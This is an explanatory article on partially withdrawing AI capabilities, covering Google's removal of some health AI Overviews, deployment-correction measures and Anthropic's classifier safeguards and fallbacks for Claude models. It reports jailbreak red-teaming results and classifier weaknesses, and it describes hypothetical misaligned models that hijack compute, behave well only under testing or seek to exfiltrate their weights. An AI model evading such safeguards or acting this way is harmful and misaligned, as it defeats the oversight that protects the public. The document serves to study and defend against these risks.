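# Withdrawing specific AI capabilities or features while keeping the core service running

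## What it means to withdraw part of an AI service

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, for two questions about liver tests. The Guardian had found that the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, and doctors feared that seriously ill people would read their results as normal. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*, slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary. The rest of the search engine worked as before, and Mathur (2026) noted in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* that Overviews still appeared for other medical topics, including cancer and mental health.

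This was a small case of partial withdrawal, which means removing or restricting part of what a deployed AI service does, or limiting who can use it, while the rest keeps running. A full shutdown takes the model offline for all its users. Developers have reason to prefer partial withdrawal because people who have nothing to do with the danger use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. Many of them use it without knowing, through products that other companies have built on it. However, whatever still runs may offer another way to reach the capability that the developer meant to remove.

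### Why the developer has to hold the model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner cloud company controls. Users never receive the model itself. They send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other companies' software reach the model), and get the results back. At any point along that path, the developer can check who is sending requests, how often, what each request contains, and what the model has written before the user sees it. The developer can also limit which outside software the model may operate, and can change any of these controls long after release.

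An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it and no one can recall it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. When the April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company cannot reverse that release. Taking down the download page would make new copies harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

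Shipping an open-weight model with restrictions attached does not help much either. Anyone who runs the model can switch off an external filter. Restrictions trained into the model last somewhat longer, but users can remove those too by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. Researchers have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can undo the resistance. A hosted model is in the same position once somebody steals its weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore limits its proposals to models whose developer, or another company upstream of the users, still controls access.

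### The deployment-corrections toolkit

Their paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers what a developer can do when pre-release testing has missed something. It sorts the responses into five groups: limits on users, limits on frequency of use, limits on capabilities or features, limits on use cases, and shutdown.

A limit on users may block particular people or admit only particular people. If a developer catches someone using its model to work on a dangerous pathogen, it can close that account. If it cannot tell who the culprits are, it can cut off everyone except customers it has already approved. With vetted access, the developer plans such a limit in advance and gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Geoblocking is another limit on users, which refuses a service or function to people who appear to be in a given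 place. All these limits depend on knowing who the user is, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is hard when people reach the model through another company's application.

Frequency limits, or throttling, cap how much a model can be used in a given period. The cap may apply to the requests people send, the calls the model makes to other software, or the number of users or applications. Suppose a propagandist wants 100,000 different posts a day, and the developer allows 50 requests an hour per account, each producing one post. One account then yields 1,200 posts a day, so the campaign needs 84 accounts, which is expensive and conspicuous. A cap also hampers agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task in many steps with little supervision, because each step counts towards the limit. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit at its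 users' request. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

Throttling does little to prevent harm that a single answer can cause. Someone who wants the design of a pathogen needs only one successful request, and any cap that leaves the service usable allows one. At most, the cap slows an attacker's trial and error in finding a wording that works. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the developer to block such output automatically before the user sees it, because afterwards the damage may already be done.

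Blocking of this sort falls under limits on capabilities or features. A chatbot might go on answering biology questions while a filter withholds anything that looks like a viral genome. The filter is usually a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous, and a good deal depends on how the developer builds it. A harmless request that the classifier blocks is a false positive. Some false positives are deliberate: the developer may set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it has the classifier block as well, so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. It can soften the cost with a fallback, sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. (O'Brien and colleagues use "fallback" more loosely, for any backup that keeps a customer going, human operators included.)

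The same group includes blunter tools. The developer can shorten the text that a model can take into account at once, end a session after a set number of exchanges, withdraw the option of fine-tuning, or stop the model from setting itself new sub-goals. The developer can rarely remove the dangerous knowledge itself. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call such removal technically elusive so far and warn that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. In most cases, then, the capability stays in the model and the restriction only blocks access to it, which is why jailbreaks matter. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so its user doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

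Limits on use cases restrict what people can use the model for. A developer might forbid its use in self-driving cars, or replace a general model with a version trained for one narrow job. O'Brien and colleagues also include limits on tool use in this group, which restrict a model's ability to act through software, such as by running code or browsing the web. A model that has lost its web browser but still answers questions could equally count as one with a feature removed, and the boundaries between the groups are generally loose. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine measures, for example by letting outside auditors fine-tune a model while everyone else can only use it as is.

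Shutting down a model can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it produced fabricated information. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, so we can learn little from either case about withdrawing a model that has been part of other people's products for a year.

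### Why prepare the measures in advance

Testing before release misses some dangers, and others arise only afterwards. Months later, users may find ways to make a model far more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Automated systems can also fail very quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A developer that still has to write the code for a restriction, or decide who may order one outside working hours, will probably act too late.

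Their other reasons concern customers. Withdrawing a model can break the applications built on it, and in some industries an interruption could cost lives. So the authors want developers to agree in advance with critical customers on backups, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit restrictions, because a minimum-uptime guarantee could otherwise pressure a company into restoring a dangerous model. Even then, a cautious developer may lose business to a less cautious one. Partial measures are meant to make the decision easier. If filtering outputs causes little disruption, a developer can do it on weak evidence and save shutdown for strong evidence. The authors also see a risk that, with such measures available, companies under competitive pressure may play down dangers before release and rely too heavily on correcting them later.

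Much of this preparation is now set out in writing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that eleven of twelve companies' safety policies include safeguards on deployed models and eight include conditions for halting deployment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes similar steps by governments. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 call on providers of generative AI to prepare for emergencies, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

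There is less operational detail. One company's policy provides for returning to an earlier version of a model and, as a last resort, removing the model from the market, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the policy for not specifying what would trigger these steps. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, looked for documented procedures that escalate from rate limits to suspending a customer, then retiring a model version, and finally closing the whole platform. It credits four vendors with partially offering this.

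### Misuse and misalignment

Which of these tools will work depends on who is trying to get around them. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Their own definition of misalignment is narrower, because it requires the model to know, in a very broad sense of "know", that it is acting against the developer's intent. They call harm that a model causes unknowingly a mistake, and Google's liver summaries look like one. Nobody was trying to get a misleading answer out of the search engine, so even a crude block did some good.

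Someone determined to misuse a model can try to get around restrictions by using jailbreaks, opening new accounts, disguising their location or taking over an approved user's account. *Deployment corrections* describes another scenario, in which a company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers but withdraws it from everyone after concluding that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

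Checking users achieves much less when the model is the problem. The same paper describes a hypothetical model with internet access that is assigned to develop a universal antiviral. One running copy hijacks requests meant for other copies to get more computing power. An automatic safeguard cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, but about 15% of the answers those customers receive still have nothing to do with their questions, and the company ends up shutting the model down. The same reasoning applies to real systems, because limiting access to trusted users doesn't help if the model misbehaves for them too.

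To guard against a misaligned model, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Under this approach, the natural things to withdraw are tools, internet access and autonomy. A misaligned model might get around these limits by finding a software route that its developer overlooked or, as O'Brien and colleagues fear, by behaving well for as long as it can tell that it is being tested. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. If a misaligned model recruited a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, for example, Shah and colleagues would apply the defences against both.

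Restricting a misaligned model may not be enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that if a model has become more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for, the operator should strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do. If losses have already followed, the paper proposes that the operator halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime, and restart it only with safeguards that have been tested successfully against its actual abilities.

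### Value kept, leakage and substitutes

Restrictions as different as a blocked search summary and a cyber tool limited to vetted users can be compared by asking the same questions about each. Value kept is the share of a service's legitimate usefulness that survives the restriction. Google kept nearly all of it when it removed summaries for two questions. The share can differ greatly between users of the same service, since a cap that a casual user never notices may ruin a business that sends thousands of requests an hour. False positives, which block legitimate requests, also lower it.

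Leakage is the share of the targeted use that still gets through the restricted service. The summaries that appeared for reworded liver questions were leakage, though they may have stopped appearing soon afterwards. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* reports that the technology site TechCrunch tried the queries shortly after and got no Overviews. How much leakage a developer can tolerate depends on the harm. One leaked pathogen design may be a catastrophe, but a throttled propaganda campaign has largely failed even if it still gets out a few hundred posts.

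A substitute is another model or tool that gives users what the restriction took away. TechCrunch found one on the same results page, where Google still offered to answer the question in its AI Mode. Substitutes reduce the loss for legitimate and malicious users alike. They also limit how long a restriction does much good, because open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A full shutdown ends leakage through the service, but it reduces value kept to zero and leaves substitutes available. Whether a partial restriction is better depends on how these quantities weigh against the size of the harm.

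Outsiders can seldom measure value kept or leakage, because the developer holds the records of what users asked and what its filters blocked. Even those records omit jailbreaks that nobody noticed. Most published figures therefore come from the companies concerned, which have an interest in showing that their restrictions leak little and keep most of the service's value. In the liver case there were no figures. Google told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals, and that its own clinicians had found the information in many instances "not inaccurate".

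## Blocking weapons-related answers: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published far more about its restrictions than Google did about its liver summaries, although nearly all the figures are its own. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safety classifiers to stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The model's other abilities remained available to everyone. Customers lost nothing they had been using, because the block was in place when Opus 4 launched.

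### What ASL-3 meant

The block followed from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a given capability threshold needed the measures of the next level.

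Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It required safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security that can stop sophisticated criminals, though not states, from stealing the weights.

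Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. The company could therefore no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. Its policy allowed it to apply a stricter standard than it was sure it needed, and it did so partly to gain practice with the safeguards before they became necessary. It kept the option of removing them if Opus 4 proved less capable than feared.

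More testing did not settle the question for later models. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such a study ends. By O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning, even evidence this weak can justify a filter.

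The same announcement introduced a complete rewrite of the policy, Version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, so it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the new text no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. A footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic relax its measures if competitors did not match them. The rewrite also dropped the higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never clearly defined, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks without explanation. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took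 effect in July, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving them and uses the term "ASL" only for protections that already exist.

### How a constitutional classifier works

The classifiers around Opus 4 are language models that Anthropic trained to recognise one kind of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the rules permit topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and forbid topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are essential for limiting false positives because they teach the classifier where harmless chemistry ends. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category for uses that may be legitimate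 but are related to the danger.

The developers then use a "helpful-only" language model, one not trained to refuse requests, to turn the rules into training examples. It writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. The developers also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless material to reduce false positives. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

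In the 2025 design, two classifiers trained on this material guard the model. Before the model answers, the input classifier checks the whole request for forbidden subjects and for attempts to make the model disguise its answer.

The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so users don't have to wait until the whole answer has been checked. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

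Training has to account for the fact that one high estimate is enough to end an answer. Each training text is labeled harmful or harmless as a whole, and training compares the classifier's estimate at every token with that label. At first, each estimate is scored separately. Over the first three-quarters of training, the scoring gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far in the text, so a single false alarm in a harmless text is also penalized at every later token.

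A lower threshold reduces leakage but produces more false positives. Sharma and colleagues set ceilings on false positives, such as a limit of half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of longer conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those ceilings.

### The 2025 results

The paper reports tests of two versions of the system, and its main figures come from both. For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype (attack it to find weaknesses), and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer by how many details it shared with the answers of a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's summary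 gives the figure as "over 3,000" hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have offered it to customers.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through.

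The researchers then built a less strict version that used less compute, with new rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from its training. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a system that had faced only automated attacks, while the thousands of hours of human attacks tested an earlier one that was too strict to use. The scope of the rules also mattered, as the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the broader CBRN rules.

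In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, but only four got past them on all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Those four worked for an average of 50 hours, and none took less than 33. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 may have been easier to beat, because they were smaller and aimed at a lower false-positive rate. At launch, they also covered only biological weapons, not the chemical weapons tested in the challenge.

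Anthropic did not claim that the block would stop every jailbreak, and it expected a highly effective universal one to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It therefore pays up to $26,000 for reports of new universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs slower but more accurate classifiers over past conversations. When it learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains the classifier on them. In a trial on old red-teaming data, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one can take days.

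### The 2026 successor

The two classifiers raised computing costs by almost a quarter, which was a serious drawback, and continued testing exposed a weakness in the design. The input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier only the answer, so an exchange could get through if neither half looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with the request that led to it. Red-teamers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

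The checks run in a cascade to reduce computation. The first classifier uses little compute, checks everything, and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier that uses more. Because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. Because Claude computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Anthropic tested this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. Out of every 2,000 requests, the probe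 sent about 110 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged about one (0.05%) for refusal.

| System in Cunningham and colleagues | Running cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
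| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's summary reports a 40-fold reduction in compute against the demanding exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold against the older pair of classifiers. Both figures are relative to other classifiers, not to the compute used to run Claude, so they can't be compared directly with the 23.7% from 2025.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

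The evidence on security rests on very few successful attacks. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability, defined here as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A second would have raised the final version's rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt above those of both intermediate designs.

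Anthropic organised and graded the tests behind all these counts. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI, also examined various versions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, using considerable effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which the programme's own participants had failed to do. The bounty results may therefore underestimate what a skilled and well-equipped attacker can achieve. For the final version, the paper reports only that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak. To address this gap, Anthropic has since worked on an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list the system as completed in October 2026, based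 on the company's own assessment.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They worry about this difference between the jailbreaks because it suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

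### Where a narrow target works and where it fails

The safeguards refuse one request in 2,000, so the service keeps nearly all its value. Refusals are this rare because the classifiers target a particular kind of help. Anthropic expects that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, and few other people have reason to ask for that sequence of instructions. The safeguards don't have to catch every isolated fact, and Anthropic gives the chemical formula of sarin as an example of information they are not meant to withhold.

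Sharma and colleagues offer a calculation, meant only as an illustration, of why partial leakage may be tolerable in such a case. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had the same 60% chance at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting full detail at every step would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and the calculation assumes that the attacker needs help at every step. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

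An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. In tests before release, the Opus 4 classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two published question sets that researchers use to measure hazardous biological knowledge. Anthropic wanted them to block much of this material, but a virologist may ask similar questions in ordinary work. The retraining trial that made jailbreaks much less successful also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Since very few people want to build weapons, most of the users the classifiers block may well be innocent. Anthropic exempts some organisations after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It offers these exemptions to customers with whom it already has a relationship, so they are of little use to a student or a new laboratory.

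This approach depends on dangerous questions looking different from ordinary ones, which is most likely when a novice is following a known route to a known weapon. The 2026 policy adds the danger that a well-funded team of trained scientists might use a model in place of the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, who could design a new weapon. Such a team would have little need for basic instructions, but would want help with experimental design, data analysis and other laboratory research tasks. Scientists developing vaccines use many of the same methods, so the team's questions could look ordinary.

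*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which researchers sought help with work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, a user at a military research institute asked for a grant application to study how to make a virus more transmissible. The classifiers flagged the request and Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that such users rarely ask for a weapon outright and that the danger comes from specialised help given a little at a time. Anthropic did not establish that these scientists meant any harm, and it withheld their names in case their research was legitimate.

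A single exchange gives a classifier little evidence of danger here, because the danger depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The developer can try to find out more about its users, or it can block a much wider range of biology and accept the loss of useful answers. Anthropic did some of each. It banned some suspicious accounts and limited others to older, weaker models. It also blocked a wider range of biology on its newer models. Claude Fable 5 at first blocked almost all biology questions, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

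## One model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. At launch, people could still ask Fable 5 about biology, but an older model answered most of those questions. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had some of the blocks removed, to a few selected customers.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong to what Anthropic calls the Mythos class, models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It later extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

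Anthropic said in its launch post that Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones in place. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, so customers could not pay to avoid the restrictions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a suspension in June under US export controls, after which Anthropic added another classifier. Apart from that suspension, the company has kept the split through two later releases.

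### What Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic blocks distillation because someone who copied Fable 5's abilities this way could release the copy without safeguards. The cybersecurity block covers writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one compromised machine to the next.

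Anthropic extended the biology block well beyond weapons questions, partly because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test it described, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. The models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone develop a gene therapy or design a dangerous virus.

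Legitimate research can look alarming too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

Anthropic's evidence on leakage is encouraging but limited. In one test, it turned off the fallback so that a block stopped the model. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of an outside partner's single-message requests for harmful cyber help, some of which used one of 30 public jailbreaks. However, the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic aims to make any remaining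 jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### How the fallback works

The classifiers check each request for the blocked subjects and for signs of a jailbreak. If none of them flags the request, Fable 5 answers, and its performance is effectively that of Mythos 5. If one does, another model answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

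With a fallback, a user whose request is blocked still gets whatever help the weaker model, Opus 4.8, can give, instead of a refusal. A student who asks how vaccines work will probably get a good explanation from either model. The fallback adds little danger because anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly. The classifiers therefore only need to restrict what the stronger model can do beyond Opus 4.8, and an innocent user blocked by mistake loses no more than that.

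Suppose that 5% of sessions trigger a block, that all sessions are equally valuable, and that an answer from Opus is 80% as valuable as one from Fable. If Anthropic refused the blocked requests outright, the service would keep 95% of its value. With the fallback to Opus, it keeps 95% plus 80% of the remaining 5%, or 99%. The 80% figure is invented, and it would be much lower for someone who needs something only the stronger model can do.

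Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much performance Fable actually loses. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, about 92% of Mythos 5.1's 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On a science benchmark two months later, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is much smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Anthropic reported for earlier models on the same test, so it shows only that any loss was small.

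But the fallback doesn't always work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the task. A block partway through a long task may therefore be much worse for the user than one slightly weaker answer.

The protection also depends on the fallback model being much less capable. By November, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test with its safeguards off, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic sent blocked biology requests to a model that strong, it would need strict safeguards on that model too, or the block would achieve very little.

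### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for good or harm), very likely benign, and clearly benign. It blocks the first two because of the danger, and the third as a safety margin. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between blocked and allowed requests, and someone using a jailbreak tries to make a dangerous request look slightly more innocent. With the third group blocked too, that request has to look clearly benign to get through.

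Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and that the classifier gives each a danger score between 0 and 1. Blocking everything above 0.8 stops 90 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones, while blocking everything above 0.3 stops 99 dangerous requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The safety margin is the band between 0.3 and 0.8. Blocking it stops nine more dangerous requests and 19,500 more harmless ones, or about 2,170 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That ratio would be unreasonable for stopping spam, but it might be justified for stopping help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The fallback makes it easier to accept, since the 19,500 harmless requests still get answers.

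The developer could block fewer harmless requests by raising the threshold again, but then the nine dangerous requests would get through. A better option is to improve the classifier. If a retrained version scored most of the harmless requests below 0.3, the developer could keep the same threshold and still stop 99 dangerous requests, while blocking perhaps 3,000 harmless ones instead of 20,000.

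Anthropic describes its August update as an improvement of this kind. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, drawing on comments from a range of experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but doesn't measure leakage.

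Anthropic estimates that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. It instead launched the model with almost all biology blocked, which gave programmers and office workers earlier access but mainly hurt people with biology questions.

Its later figures describe further reductions. All of them come from Anthropic, and they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Release or update | Reported figure | What Anthropic counted |
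|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback |
| August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across its products |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Blocks in early testing on three products |

The November figure combines a drop of about 60% in cyber blocks and about 40% in biology blocks. Multiplying the successive reductions would now put biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level and cyber blocks at about 16%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and models.

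Some of the improvement also came from allowing more kinds of request. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The company lists this as one reason for the 60% fall, which it describes in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions. A developer that stops blocking a whole category will block less even if its classifier is no more accurate. In its system card for Fable 5.1 (a technical report on the model's safety), Anthropic explained that it had chosen a wider safety margin for its cyber safeguards because the model was better at cyber tasks, and that they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

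### What the averages hide

According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, while its earlier tests on Sonnet 4.5 found a refusal rate of one request in 2,000. These figures don't show how much more often Fable 5 blocks a request, because the first counts sessions and the second counts requests. If blocks occurred at random in one request out of 2,000, and every session contained 100 requests, nearly 5% of sessions would include at least one block. Anthropic also published the 95% figure on the day of release, so it can only reflect use before the general public had the model.

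The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% covers every fallback, including those that correctly stopped something dangerous. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted, if the early data were representative. The figure does not show who was in those sessions.

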